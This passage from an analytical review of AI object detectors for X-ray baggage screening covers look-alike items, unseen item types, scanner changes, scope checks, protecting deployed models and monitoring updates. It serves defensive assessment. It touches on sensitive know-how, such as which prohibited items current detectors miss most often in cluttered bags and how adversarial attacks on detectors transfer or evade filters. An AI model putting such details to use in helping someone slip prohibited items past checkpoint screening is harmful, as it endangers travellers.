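Straight knives, the smallest class, gained least from both defences. But they were also the hardest class to detect before any attack, and utility knives did nearly as badly with random patches despite having the most examples. Adversarial training didn't make straight knives harder to detect in ordinary scans, where their AP rose from 0.38 to 0.41. Even this smallest class has 809 examples, so the results don't show how the defences would affect a class with ten or fifty.

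A developer can determine how adversarial training and imbalance correction affect a particular detector by training four versions: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. Each version needs to be tested against attacks made specifically for it, with thresholds set so that all four have the same false-alarm rate. If adversarial training lowers the detection rate for hammers on ordinary scans, and the imbalance correction doesn't restore it, the site would miss hammers that the detector now finds in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen.

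## Handling unfamiliar items, look-alikes and new scanners

A detector can also fail on a bag nobody has manipulated, because the bag contains an item it never learned to recognize or the image comes from an unfamiliar scanner. Carruthers recommends more "edge case handling" for these cases, but the term covers problems with different causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

| Cause | Symptom | Test | Remedy |
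|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless look-alikes | False alarms keep falling on the same few kinds of object | Scan harmless bags with and without a look-alike | Add look-alikes to the training data, with labels |
| Item types absent from training | No alarm, or an alarm with the wrong label | Leave a type out of training, then test on it | Scan and label the new type; until then, rely on operators or another test |
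| Unusual views and heavy overlap | Misses cluster in crowded bags or at certain angles | Scan the same items at several angles and levels of clutter | Train on more such scans; use a second view or CT |
| New scanners | Detection or false-alarm rates change for many types at once | Put the same bags through both machines | Retrain with scans from the new machine |

An assessor should look for a scanner effect first, because it can distort all the other tests.

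### Harmless look-alikes

Gaus and colleagues ran an early look-alike test in 2019. They scanned 200 bags holding harmless objects with the general outline of a firearm, and 200 holding real firearms or knives. They call the harmless objects "adversarial", but they didn't tailor them to any model, and they were looking for false alarms.

They tested three detector designs, each with a smaller and a larger backbone. They trained each of these on SIXray and, separately, on Dbf3, Durham University's own collection of cabin-bag scans. These are the results with the larger backbone:

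| Detector | Training data | Real items detected | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Dbf3 | 81% | 11.5% |
| Mask R-CNN | Dbf3 | 80% | 12.5% |
| RetinaNet | Dbf3 | 80% | 20.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIXray | 63.5% | 10% |
| Mask R-CNN | SIXray | 70.5% | 13.5% |
| RetinaNet | SIXray | 40.5% | 5% |

The twelve trained models flagged between 5% and 21% of the look-alikes. On test images from their own datasets, their false-positive rates were at most 0.36%.

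The model that achieved the 5% figure, which Gaus and colleagues highlight in their abstract as a sign of promise, found only 40.5% of the real items. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 0%. The models had different trade-offs between misses and false alarms, so the table can't show which is best at telling a firearm from a look-alike. To show that, Gaus and colleagues would have had to adjust each model's alarm threshold until all the models found the same share of real items, and then compare the false alarms.

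The test scans also came from a scanner used for neither training set, and they included no ordinary harmless bags. Some of the false alarms may therefore have been unrelated to the look-alikes. A site can isolate the effect of look-alikes by scanning each harmless bag twice, once with the look-alike and once without. If 6 of 200 bags raise an alarm without it and 30 do with it, the look-alikes add 12 percentage points to the false-alarm rate.

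A look-alike causes more false alarms the more often passengers carry it. One that appears in one bag in 100 and sets off the detector 20% of the time causes 20 alarms in 10,000 bags, a small part of the 500 that a site with a 5% false-alarm rate already handles. If it appeared in one bag in ten, it would cause 200. It therefore makes sense to choose test objects from the site's own false alarms, starting with the most frequent, rather than from a list of things someone thinks resemble a gun.

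### Labelling harmless objects

Carruthers also recommends labelling "no-class" objects, because training an ordinary detector treats everything outside a labelled box as background. Training therefore lowers the score of an unlabelled knife as well as an unlabelled umbrella, which teaches the model to miss prohibited items. Labelling harmless objects teaches the model what to ignore.

A missing label does more harm as the detector improves. An unlabelled knife adds about 0.1 to the loss when the detector scores it 0.1, and about 1.6 when the detector scores it 0.8.

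Labelling an umbrella can help a detector even though an unlabelled one already counts as background. Many two-stage detectors learn from only a sample of the background boxes in each image. If training draws 400 of 2,000 at random, the box around an unlabelled umbrella has a 20% chance of being included. If the umbrella is labelled as an object, training can use it every time. Giving umbrellas their own class also encourages the network to learn what distinguishes them from batons, whereas the background class groups them with shoes and empty space. Focal loss has partly the same effect because it emphasises hard examples.

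There is little direct evidence that such labels help. HiXray labels laptops and phones, but the published comparisons don't include a detector trained without those labels. The closest evidence is the improvement Zhang and colleagues got by adding harmless images to PIDray, but they didn't label the objects in those images.

Someone should confirm that each object is harmless before labelling it harmless, ideally by opening the bag, because a prohibited item with a harmless label is worse than one with no label. Labels should also describe what an object is, not whether passengers may carry it, so that a site can change its rules about scissors by changing which labels raise an alarm, without retraining the detector. After adding look-alikes to the training data, the developer has to measure detection of the real items again, because a detector trained on 500 imitation firearms and 50 real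 ones may well have become less likely to flag the real ones.

### Item types absent from training

Gao and colleagues consider missing categories one of the main faults of public X-ray datasets. They assembled XSeg to address this, with 98,644 images and 30 categories, while the other datasets in their comparison have at most 21 categories. Part of the increase comes from splitting existing categories, such as scissors and cleavers, by whether the handle is metal or plastic. This is useful for an audit because an average for "scissors" could hide a detector's poor performance on one kind.

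No list of categories can include every item, and XSeg doesn't test how a model handles items outside its list. Gao and colleagues trained and tested their model, APSAM, on the same categories. They describe further tests on PIDray and PIXray as evidence of generalisation across domains, but both datasets also supplied training images.

APSAM traces the outline of an item that a person has already found and clicked on, so it isn't a detector either. It is best suited to speeding up labelling once a site has scans of a new type of item. On XSeg's test images, its outlines had a mean IoU of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for a general-purpose model adapted to the same data. It doesn't need the item's name, so it might trace new types equally well, though nobody seems to have tested this.

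To measure how well a detector handles item types missing from its training data, a developer can remove every image of one type, such as hammers, retrain the detector, and test it on bags that contain hammers. Any box over the hammer counts as a success, even if the detector labels it a wrench, because the alarm still stops the bag. The same bags without hammers serve as a control. If 30 of 100 bags raise an alarm with the hammer and 5 without it, the detector gives some protection against an unseen type, but not much.

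The developer should repeat this for several types, since the result depends on whether the training data contain something similar, as wrenches are to hammers. The detector may draw no boxes around a type unlike anything in the data, and the plan then has to name an operator or another test to find it.

#### Screening with vision-language models

Another approach uses vision-language models, which learn to connect images with text, so a user can ask about an item by name even if no one drew boxes around it in the training data. Wen and colleagues cite poor generalisation to unseen types as a reason for building OneFocus, which starts from Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model. They trained it on their own dataset, MMXray, and tested it on STCray, which they had kept out of training. STING-BEE is an earlier vision-language model for baggage.

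| Model | X-ray training data | Question-answering score | Localisation (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | 48.0 − 15.5 = 32.5 | 0.211 |
| STING-BEE | MMXray | 42.4 | 0.388 |
| OneFocus | MMXray | 48.0 | 0.431 |
| STING-BEE | STCray | 52.8 | 0.465 |

X-ray training added the 15.5 points shown in the first row and doubled the localisation score. OneFocus also came fairly close to a model trained on STCray itself. These results are decent evidence that OneFocus copes with images from another source, but weaker evidence that it copes with new types of item, because Wen and colleagues don't separate the items it had trained on from those it hadn't.

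OneFocus is also much worse than an ordinary detector at locating items. On PIDray its mAP50 was 0.185, about a third of what the weakest detector trained by Isaac-Medina and colleagues scored on that dataset's hidden items. Wen and colleagues report that OneFocus makes location errors when several items look alike.

One group of the questions put to OneFocus is close to a look-alike test, because it uses deceptive wording to ask about items, such as laptops, that may not be in the image. OneFocus answered 69.7% of these correctly, compared with 68.9% for LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model without X-ray training. A site could try a model like OneFocus as a second check on bags that are hard for the detector to classify, but these results don't support replacing the detector with it.

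DET-COMPASS, a public dataset listed by Wen and colleagues, might be a better test of unfamiliar types. It has 370 classes but only 1,928 images, about five per class. That is too few to train on, but an assessor could test a detector on the pooled images from all the classes it has never seen.

### Unusual views and heavy overlap

A familiar item can become unfamiliar when it lies at an odd angle or under other things. The effect differs greatly between types. These are the AP scores of Cascade R-CNN in the tests by Isaac-Medina and colleagues:

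| Item | PIDray, easy set | PIDray, hidden set |
|---|---|---|
| Handcuffs | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Wrench | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Baton | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Bullet | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Lighter | 0.84 | 0.13 |

An assessor who saw only the easy set would rank batons alongside handcuffs. But the two sets contain different bags, so the table can't show how much of each fall comes from overlap. A tester could measure this by scanning the same item in the same bag, first alone and then with more and more belongings around it, and could vary the angle in the same way.

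More training scans of crowded bags are the obvious remedy, and composited images can supply many of them, though not new angles.

When a single flat image lacks information the detector needs, a second view may help more than further training. If a detector misses 20% of items in each of two views, and the misses are independent, it misses only 4% in both. In practice the misses will tend to coincide, because a small item is small from most directions, so the real figure will lie between 4% and 20%. Two views also give the detector two chances to raise a false alarm. Gaus and colleagues cite earlier work on handguns in which combining several views worked better than using one.

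### Moving to another scanner

A new scanner can change the colours, resolution and beam angle. Framing also varies between datasets. In the comparison by Isaac-Medina and colleagues, bags tend to fill the picture in SIXray, while OPIXray and PIDray images have large areas of white background.

The 2019 study by Gaus and colleagues is often encouraging on this point. SIXray comes from a Nuctech scanner in a metro system, and Dbf3 from a Smiths Detection scanner and cabin bags. The abstract gives an mAP of 0.87 for performance across scanners, but the detailed results are 0.85 in one direction and 0.91 in the other. These are the AP scores for Faster R-CNN:

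| Trained on | Tested on | Firearms | Knives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIXray | SIXray | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Dbf3 | SIXray | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Dbf3 | Dbf3 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| SIXray | Dbf3 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Switching scanners between training and testing barely reduced performance in one direction. In the other, the detector trained on a different scanner outperformed the one trained on the test scanner, so the choice of training images must have mattered more than the machine.

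The other designs did less well. When trained on SIXray and tested on Dbf3, RetinaNet scored 0.66 on knives, compared with 0.73 when trained on Dbf3, and Mask R-CNN scored 0.72 compared with 0.80. The look-alike test also gives reason for caution. Its scans of real items came from that third scanner, and the Faster R-CNN trained on SIXray found 63.5% of those items, compared with all of the items in SIXray's own test images. Those bags may have been harder in other ways, but a buyer who read only the mAP of 0.87 would not have expected this result. Cani and colleagues also saw a sharp drop with YOLOv8 after a change of scanner.

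None of these studies put the same bags through two machines, so their comparisons can't separate the effect of the scanner from differences in items, luggage and passengers. A site that is replacing a scanner can avoid this problem by scanning the same bags on the old and new machines while it still has both. It can use 200 bags with prohibited items and 1,000 harmless ones, then compare the two machines' detection and false-alarm rates at the same threshold.

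#### Adapting with unlabelled scans

If the detector does worse on the new scanner, the most reliable fix is to retrain it on labelled scans from that machine. Adapting it with unlabelled scans takes less work. *ALDI-ray* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) applied an existing method of this kind, ALDI++, to EDS, an X-ray dataset whose three parts have different imaging conditions.

The method keeps two copies of the detector, a student and a teacher. The student trains on labelled images from the old source. It also trains on heavily altered, unlabelled images from the new source, learning to match the teacher's predictions on lightly altered versions of the same images. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's past parameters, which makes its predictions steadier.

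Averaged over the six possible moves between the three parts, mAP rose from 0.402 without adaptation to 0.564 with it. However, the paper's tables are inconsistent. Its scores for the ten classes average 0.496 without adaptation and 0.620 with it, so the improvement may be closer to 0.12 than 0.16. The score for umbrellas fell from 0.85 to 0.77 with adaptation.

A better backbone mattered just as much. With the same adaptation, replacing the old VGG-16 network with a transformer raised the average to 0.725. Heidari and colleagues don't report results for the transformer without adaptation, so it is unclear how much their adaptation method adds to a modern detector.

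The experiment used EDS, which has balanced numbers of items in each part, but unlabelled scans from real passengers at a checkpoint contain hardly any prohibited items. The student would therefore learn a lot about how harmless bags look on the new machine and little about knives. If the teacher misses a knife, the student also learns to miss it. A site should still scan some test items on the new machine, labelling some of the scans for training and keeping others for the final test.

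### CRaFT-XDet and scanners that the developer has never seen

It would be better still to train a detector once and have it work on any scanner. Hossain and colleagues claim substantial progress towards this with CRaFT-XDet, which extends YOLOv8. They trained it on images that they describe as SIXray and tested it on two other datasets without retraining:

| Test data | mAP50 | mAP50:95 | Recall |
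|---|---|---|---|
| SIXray | 0.939 | 0.802 | 0.879 |
| OPIXray | 0.885 | 0.420 | 0.840 |
| HiXray | 0.817 | 0.495 | 0.798 |

The mAP50 falls by only 0.05 and 0.12. The much larger falls in mAP50:95 reflect looser boxes.

To stop the detector from relying on clues that hold for only one scanner, training divides the images into groups and adds a penalty when the final classifier could do better on a group if it were tuned to that group. The penalty makes the network favour features that work equally well in all the groups.

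Ideally each group would contain images from one scanner, but the researchers had no record of which scanner took which image. So they masked out the detected items, clustered the images by what remained, and treated the five clusters as separate scanners. Gaus and colleagues describe SIXray as coming from a single make of scanner, so the clusters may well reflect kinds of luggage instead.

The paper also includes a theorem that the penalty leads to predictions based on the item alone. The theorem assumes no hidden common causes and groups that differ only in their backgrounds. The full result also requires an infinitely strong penalty and an unlimited number of groups. A real change of scanner breaks the assumption about backgrounds, because it changes the colour and sharpness of the knife as well as of the bag around it. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that the penalty would help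 a site with a new scanner.

The paper's experiments don't establish whether the penalty improves transfer to another scanner. On SIXray, adding only the penalty to YOLOv8 raised mAP50 from 0.877 to 0.920, but Hossain and colleagues give no OPIXray or HiXray scores for plain YOLOv8 or for CRaFT-XDet without the penalty.

CRaFT-XDet also splits the coloured picture into two parts that stand in for the low- and high-energy images. The split relies on the scanner's colour table, and the researchers acknowledge that an unusual table may require recalibration.

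The paper describes SIXray as having 13,728 images and twelve classes, including handcuffs and lighters, which aren't in SIXray. The balanced mixture of SIXray and PIDray described earlier also has 13,728 images and twelve classes, and some of its images are altered copies of others. If Hossain and colleagues used this mixture, randomly dividing the images could have put copies of the same scan in both the training and the test data, which would inflate the score of 0.939.

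The HiXray result is harder still to explain. If the twelve classes are PIDray's, the model has no class for laptops, phones, tablets, water or cosmetics. It could score on at most three of HiXray's eight classes, which would limit its mAP to 3/8, or 0.375. The researchers must have merged or dropped some classes to reach 0.817, but they don't say how. Until they publish the class mapping and someone repeats the test, a buyer shouldn't treat these figures as evidence that a detector can work on a new scanner without retraining.

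### Scope checks

Training will not prepare a detector for every unfamiliar bag. A scope check is meant to recognise the others and send them to a person or another test. Developers can build this check in several ways, each suited to different failures.

The simplest method uses the detector's own confidence. For example, a site might set its alarm threshold at 0.5 and refer any bag whose highest score falls between 0.3 and 0.5. This is easy to add and catches items that the detector partly recognises. But an unfamiliar item may score 0.02, the same as a shoe, so an empty result could mean either that the bag is harmless or that the detector failed to recognise a threat.

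A second method ignores the boxes and measures how far the image lies from the training data. The backbone turns each image into a list of numbers, f. The developer records the mean m of these lists over the training images and their covariance matrix S, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. A common measure of distance is

D = √((f − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − m))

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to differences in numbers that usually vary little. For example, two unrelated numbers might have standard deviations of 1 and 10. If an image differs from the mean by 5 in each, the difference is five standard deviations in the first and half a standard deviation in the second, so D is about 5.

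Distance from the training data works best when the whole image has changed, as with a new scanner. The site can then average over many bags instead of judging each one separately. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations is too small to notice in a single image, but the mean of 1,000 images normally varies by only about 0.03 standard deviations, so the same shift in the mean is more than six times the usual variation. The right response is to stop relying on the detector until it has passed a test on the new machine, since referring bags one by one would mean referring nearly all of them.

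Distance works less well for finding a single strange item. If the item covers 1% of the picture, averaging over the whole picture shrinks its effect a hundredfold. The developer can measure the distance in each cell of the backbone's grid, but every cell adds another chance of a false referral. With 1,000 independent cells, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking strange in a harmless bag, the check would refer 9.5% of harmless bags.

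Anomaly detection goes further by learning only what ordinary bags look like. One common design trains a network to reconstruct harmless scans and flags the regions that it reconstructs badly. This approach needs no examples of prohibited items, which makes it appealing for types that nobody has scanned. However, it can also flag harmless but unusual items, such as a trumpet. *Unsupervised Anomaly Instance Segmentation for Baggage Threat Recognition* (2021) applies anomaly detection to baggage.

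Software can check for heavy overlap more directly, without a neural network. Where hardly any of the beam gets through, the image is dark and holds almost no information about what is there. The software can measure how much of the bag is this dark and refer the bag for further inspection if the amount exceeds a set limit.

### Are the referred bags the right ones?

If a scope check refers 2% of 10,000 bags to a person, reviewing those 200 bags at one minute each takes more than three hours. The check is useful only if the detector makes more errors on those bags than on 200 picked at random.

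Suppose a test of 10,000 bags includes 100 with an item that the detector misses. A random sample of 200 bags would include about 2 of those 100, and would include 6 or more less than 2% of the time. If a check refers 200 bags and 30 of them are among those 100, it is clearly doing better than chance.

Lowering the alarm threshold is a tougher comparison. It could also flag 200 more bags, the highest-scoring ones that the detector passed. If those bags contain 28 of the missed items, the scope check adds very little for its extra complexity. The results should also be listed separately for each cause, because a check that finds every bag from an unfamiliar scanner may find no unfamiliar items.

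The number of items found also depends on how operators respond to a referral. If they look at the same image again and recognise half of the items, the 30 referrals lead to 15 finds. If they opened the bags, they would find more but take longer. Where an operator already views every image, a referral helps only if it leads to a closer look or a search.

These items are far rarer in real traffic than in such a test. If one bag in 10,000 contains an item that the detector misses, the same check with the same operators would find one such item in about every 67,000 bags, after about 1,300 referrals. That many referrals may be worthwhile to find a firearm but not a pair of scissors.

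There seems to be no published field evidence on these checks for baggage screening. Carruthers, who recommends "scope modelling", gives no referral rate and no count of errors caught. Before relying on a check, a site can gather its own evidence by having the software record which bags it would refer, without actually referring them. Authorised testers can add bags with unfamiliar items to the normal flow. Staff then examine the recorded bags and an equal number chosen at random, without knowing which ones the software chose.

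## Protecting the model once it is deployed

A detector that passes all these tests is still a set of files that someone could copy, replace or reconfigure. Carruthers recommends securing "the AI's physical container" to keep data and analyses confidential, but doesn't explain the phrase. The word "physical" suggests the casing of the device that runs the model, but in computing a container is also a software package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The OECD's entry on the same work, *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry*, suggests that the phrase may refer to software, since it mentions an examination of "data, models, and APIs" (an API is the interface through which other programs send requests to the model). A site needs to protect both the device and the software, because an intruder could reach the model over the network or a technician could remove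 a disk.

### What is worth copying or changing

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from a European standards body, requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. For a screening detector, the inventory would include at least these:

| Asset | If someone copies or reads it | If someone changes it |
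|---|---|---|
| Model files | They can develop white-box attacks elsewhere | The detector may ignore a chosen type of item |
| Training images | They learn which items and views are rare | The next version learns the errors |
| Confidence scores | They get feedback on an attempted attack | Scope checks stop working |
| Alarm thresholds | They learn how far a score has to fall | Alarms can stop although the model is intact |
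| Update channel | They obtain each new version | One false update can reach every site |
| Logs and test results | They learn which items the detector misses | Evidence of other tampering disappears |

The assessor's report of test results is easy to overlook, but it needs as much protection as the model. Any good audit produces a table of detection rates for each item and condition, which would help even a smuggler who knows nothing about machine learning.

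Model extraction means obtaining a working copy of a model. An attacker can copy the files or, as *Machine learning principles* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes, query the model repeatedly and build a substitute from its outputs. A passenger can do neither at a checkpoint. The threat comes from insiders, maintenance staff, network intruders and anyone who obtains a discarded machine. Advai (2024) describes a military exercise about this last risk, in which participants analysed AI models found on an enemy laptop.

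A stolen model can also reveal something about its training images. DHS vets developers before they can see images of specially prepared bags, so it would be inconsistent to leave a model trained on such images on an unprotected disk. The NCSC treats a model as a representation of its training data and advises disposing of it as one would dispose of that data, especially when the model runs outside a controlled environment.

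An attacker does not need a copy of the model to tamper with it. With write access to the right file, they could replace the model or raise the alarm threshold for one class. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* reports that the NCSC lists manipulation of model files and attacks on hardware among seven classes of attack. According to the same report, the NCSC considers ordinary cybersecurity essential but says defences specific to machine learning are often immature.

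The number of copies of the model depends on where the software runs. At an airport with 50 scanners, running it on each scanner puts 50 copies in public buildings. A central server needs only one copy, but every scanner needs a network connection to it, and an intruder who gains access to the server can affect all 50 lanes.

### Encryption, signatures and separation

Encrypting the model files protects them if someone steals a disk or buys an old scanner, but only if the key is stored securely. If the key is on the same disk, the thief can decrypt the files. A security chip can hold the key instead and release it only when the computer starts with the expected software, so the files cannot be decrypted by moving the disk to another machine. Encryption also simplifies disposal, because destroying the key makes any forgotten copy of the encrypted files unreadable.

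Encryption doesn't protect the model from someone who controls the running machine, because the computer has to decrypt the model to run it. The main drawback is administrative. If the chip fails and nobody has a safe way to restore the key, the lane loses its detector. Decades of use outside AI support encryption as a way to protect stored files, including a detector's.

Digital signatures protect the model from being replaced. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file does. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for model components they supply to others. But an attacker who can replace a model on a download server may also be able to replace the hash beside it. A digital signature avoids this problem because only the holder of a private key can produce it. The scanner refuses any file without a valid signature.

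The signature should also cover the thresholds, the class list and the software that prepares the images. NIST (2026), in a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. If the network is signed but its alarm threshold is left in an editable text file, an attacker can change the threshold instead, which is easier than tampering with the network.

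A signature shows who approved a file, not how well the model works, so a developer can sign a model that misses more hammers than the last one. An old version with a known weakness also still has a valid signature, so the scanner should reject versions older than the one installed. But this would prevent operators from going back to an earlier version when an update fails. One solution is to allow a return only when two authorised people approve it.

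ECAC's public list identifies the tested screening software by version number. If testers also recorded a hash of the files they tested, an airport could confirm that it is running the same files.

Tamper-evident seals and switches that detect an open casing can reveal physical tampering with the machine. Both are cheap, but a broken seal is useful only if someone inspects it. Technicians also break seals when they open the machine for legitimate work, so inspectors have to compare seal numbers with maintenance records.

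Separating the screening network from office systems and the internet makes both theft and tampering harder. NIST's outline includes controls on partitioning and on preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data). But remote maintenance, central image viewing and cloud-based detection all need connections. Without connections, technicians may have to bring updates on portable drives, which can carry malicious software into the network. Allowing a few monitored connections is better than forbidding all of them and relying on drives that nobody checks. Training images don't need to be kept at the airport, and ETSI restricts non-public training data to training and development environments.

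### Limiting what the answers reveal

Access control limits who can use a model and what they see. The NCSC distinguishes ordinary users, service engineers and system administrators, who need different levels of detail. An operator needs a bounding box and a label, while an engineer who sets thresholds also needs the confidence scores, but perhaps only during a maintenance session.

A model is harder to attack when its output is less detailed, because the attacker gets less feedback. In the earlier example of a simple model, a random change to the image moved the score by about 0.02, which lowers a confidence of 80% to 79.7%. An attacker could detect that change if the system showed confidence to three decimal places, but not if it showed only an alarm. The NCSC cautions that some attacks need only the final output, although they are technically more difficult. Operators lose little if the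 scores are hidden, since a threshold has already decided what appears on their screen. Testers still need the scores to check the model's calibration and scope.

Limiting the number of queries offers only modest protection. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and a hold-baggage system like the one at Maastricht analyses 1,800 bags an hour. A limit set just above that rate would allow 1,000 queries in about 33 minutes, and a lower one would hold up baggage.

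Having the detector accept only images signed by the scanner would be more effective, because each query would then require putting a bag through the machine. NIST proposes restricting inputs to trusted sources as a general control. Signing would also stop an intruder from altering an image between the scanner and the detector. The scanner's manufacturer has to build in the signing, which may take negotiation if another company supplies the detection software.

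Logs can expose an attack, although they don't prevent one. The NCSC notes that attackers often query a model much faster than ordinary users, and a run of nearly identical images would be just as suspicious. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions. The logs should go to a separate machine, because an intruder who controls the detector could otherwise erase them. They take up storage and contain pictures of passengers' belongings, so a site has to decide how long to keep them and who may see them.

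### The NCSC's tests with Advai

Experiments on object detectors are much scarcer than advice on securing them. In one NCSC-sponsored study, Advai attacked five open-source detectors using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Carruthers (2024) reports in *Uncovering the Vulnerabilities of Object Detection Models* that the attacks changed each pixel by about 1% of its range, or two to three steps out of 255. DETR, the transformer-based model, was the most robust and YOLOv5 the least, with Faster R-CNN in between.

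Advai then tried JPEG compression as a filter. JPEG shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, which removes much of a faint perturbation. The system can compress every image before detection, or it can run the detector on both the original and the compressed image and treat a large disagreement between the results as a sign of manipulation. Carruthers calls the method highly effective at restoring the detectors' performance, even across models that differed greatly in vulnerability.

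He also says that the defence works only against attacks that use the model's gradients, and may be less effective against a closed-box attacker, who doesn't need them. This limitation matters for a site that keeps its model secret, because its attackers would have to use closed-box attacks. The defence also relies on JPEG compression being hard to include in the calculations that produce an attack. An attacker who knows about the filter may find a way around this, and the article doesn't describe a test against such an attacker.

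JPEG compression has a narrower use as a defense in baggage screening than in photography. It may remove faint changes to an image file, but it leaves in place the large, strong change that an adversarial object produces. Digitally signing images also addresses the threat of altered files and loses no detail, so it is probably the better choice. A site that still wants to try compression should check that it doesn't lower the detection rate for small items.

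### How much secrecy is worth

Most of these measures are meant to keep the model secret, and they deny an attacker white-box access. But attacks can transfer between detectors, as in the X-Adv tests, so secrecy makes an attack less reliable and harder to prepare without removing the weakness in the model.

An attacker's surrogate model works best if it resembles the real detector. The NCSC warns that naming the public model from which a product was built can help someone develop an attack on a surrogate built from the same model. Developers often build screening detectors on public backbones, so vendors should be cautious about naming theirs in marketing material. Withholding the name offers limited protection, however, because there are few popular backbones and an attacker could try several.

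Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time with access to the model and 30% without it. Keeping the model files secret halves the success rate. Retraining the model to lower the rate to 20% in both cases gives more protection, and still works after a leak. Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except the key, which a site can quickly replace. Replacing a leaked detector takes longer because the model must be retrained and, in Europe, go through at least a simulator re-test. The new model may also share weaknesses with the leaked one, since attacks transfer between models.

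Secrecy also has a drawback, because it keeps out people who could find weaknesses before attackers do. It kept Liu and colleagues from testing a vendor's own detection software. Official testers can face the same obstacle. *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* says one limitation of its approach is that suppliers may be reluctant to share information with the government customer. The related policy brief *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (2024), from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, proposes contract clauses that require suppliers to share evidence with reviewers.

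Vendors reasonably object that every extra person with access could leak the model. To address this, a few vetted testers can work on the vendor's premises or in a government laboratory, without taking copies away. They can report the detection rates to the buyer and the regulator and publish only the method. Outside researchers need less access, and for them ETSI requires a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The NCSC also recommends giving researchers consent to report and publish what they find. A buyer should be wary of a vendor that offers secrecy as its main evidence of robustness, since an outsider cannot tell whether a detector has survived attacks or has never been attacked.

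### How far the official guidance goes

ETSI adopted its standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The wording matters to a buyer. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation:

| ETSI requires | ETSI recommends |
|---|---|
| Security testing before release | Independent security testers |
| Hashes for supplied model components | Checks that outputs don't help users reverse engineer the model |
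| Logs of system and user actions | Analysis of those logs for anomalies and drift |
| Tested plans for incidents and recovery | The ability to restore a known good state |
| Security updates, where possible | New security tests after major updates |

A vendor could meet every requirement in the left-hand column and still test its own system, never read its logs and skip new tests after a major update. A checkpoint's operator can prevent this by writing the right-hand column into the contract.

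The NCSC's current principles are undated, but they link to material from February 2024 and follow an earlier version, *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). They offer general advice, and the NCSC says explicitly that they are not a checklist.

NIST's controls are less settled. NIST had planned a full draft for predictive AI by the middle of the year, but the page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), a project renamed in October 2026, still offers the January outline. The outline's two examples are predicting machine failures and sorting job applications. It assumes a system of "moderate" impact, but an agency might well rate a checkpoint higher.

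The documents agree on most points, but they aren't independent. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says ETSI's standard builds on guidelines from the NCSC and its US counterpart, CISA. The documents' agreement shows which controls experts consider sensible, but there seem to be no published figures on how much any of them reduces model theft or tampering at a checkpoint.

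### Watching for changes in operation

Monitoring has to catch both tampering and ordinary decline, and according to the NCSC, a site can't rely on the model itself to detect a rise in its error rate. A simple way to detect tampering is to replay the same few hundred recorded scans every morning. A fixed model should give nearly the same boxes and scores each time, so any real difference means the model, a threshold or some other setting has changed. The check takes minutes and needs no statistics. The site should store the reference scans and expected answers on another machine, so that someone who alters the detector can't alter them too.

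Replayed scans can't reveal a fault in the scanner, so the site also needs real test bags. If the detector normally finds 90% of the test items, the site might investigate whenever the detector misses 10 or more in a batch of 50. A detector still working at 90% would trigger an investigation in about 2.5% of batches, and one whose detection rate had fallen to 70% would trigger it in about 96%. At ten test bags a day, a batch takes five days. The site also has to vary the test items, because a test that always uses the same pistol only checks whether the detector can find that pistol.

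The number of false alarms on ordinary traffic is a third signal. If a site screens 2,000 harmless bags a day with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the expected daily count is about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. Holiday luggage and weather will add variation, so the site should set its limits from its own records. A fall to 60 deserves as much attention as a rise to 140, because someone may have raised the detector's threshold.

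### Testing each update

The NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new one, because its results may differ considerably from the old model's, particularly on inputs near the limits of what the old model could handle. Rare items are among those inputs, so average performance on common items is a poor test of an update.

ETSI's recommendation covers only "major" updates, so somebody must decide which updates are major. The replay test can help if every update goes through it, however small, and any unexplained difference leads to a fuller test. If the vendor expects differences because it has retrained the model, the fuller test is needed anyway.

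The NCSC also suggests running several models in parallel before a release. The new version can analyse the same bags as the old one for a week or two without showing its results to operators. If the two disagree on 200 of 20,000 bags, staff can examine those images to see which version was right. This takes little work, but it can't reveal items that both versions miss, and real traffic contains so few prohibited items that the site still needs test bags.

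An airport that installs a security patch immediately may be running an uncertified configuration, but waiting leaves it exposed to a known flaw. ECAC's lighter process for changes that don't affect detection should shorten the wait. The purchase contract can specify how soon the vendor must submit a patch and what the site does in the meantime.

### Returning to manual screening

Sometimes the right response is to switch the detector off. The site should decide in advance what triggers this, because a supervisor facing a long queue will be reluctant to make it longer. Either an invalid signature or an unexplained difference in the replay test should be enough. Advai recommends a similar approach in *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, which uses the points where a model fails under stress to set the limits of its use.

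If the detector stops, the screen must make this obvious. An operator who sees only images without boxes may assume that every bag is harmless. NIST's list of proposed controls includes fail-safe procedures, and a screening detector fails safely when the operator sees a clear message that no automated analysis has taken place.

Where operators already view every image, they can carry on without the detector's boxes. Where they view only the images that raise an alarm, the detector is much harder to replace. Suppose 1,000 bags pass through each hour, 5% raise an alarm, and an operator needs 15 seconds per image. Viewing the alarms takes about 13 minutes of each hour, so one operator is enough. Viewing every image takes more than four hours of work each hour, so the site needs five operators. If it doesn't have them, it has to slow the flow of bags or send some to another checkpoint.

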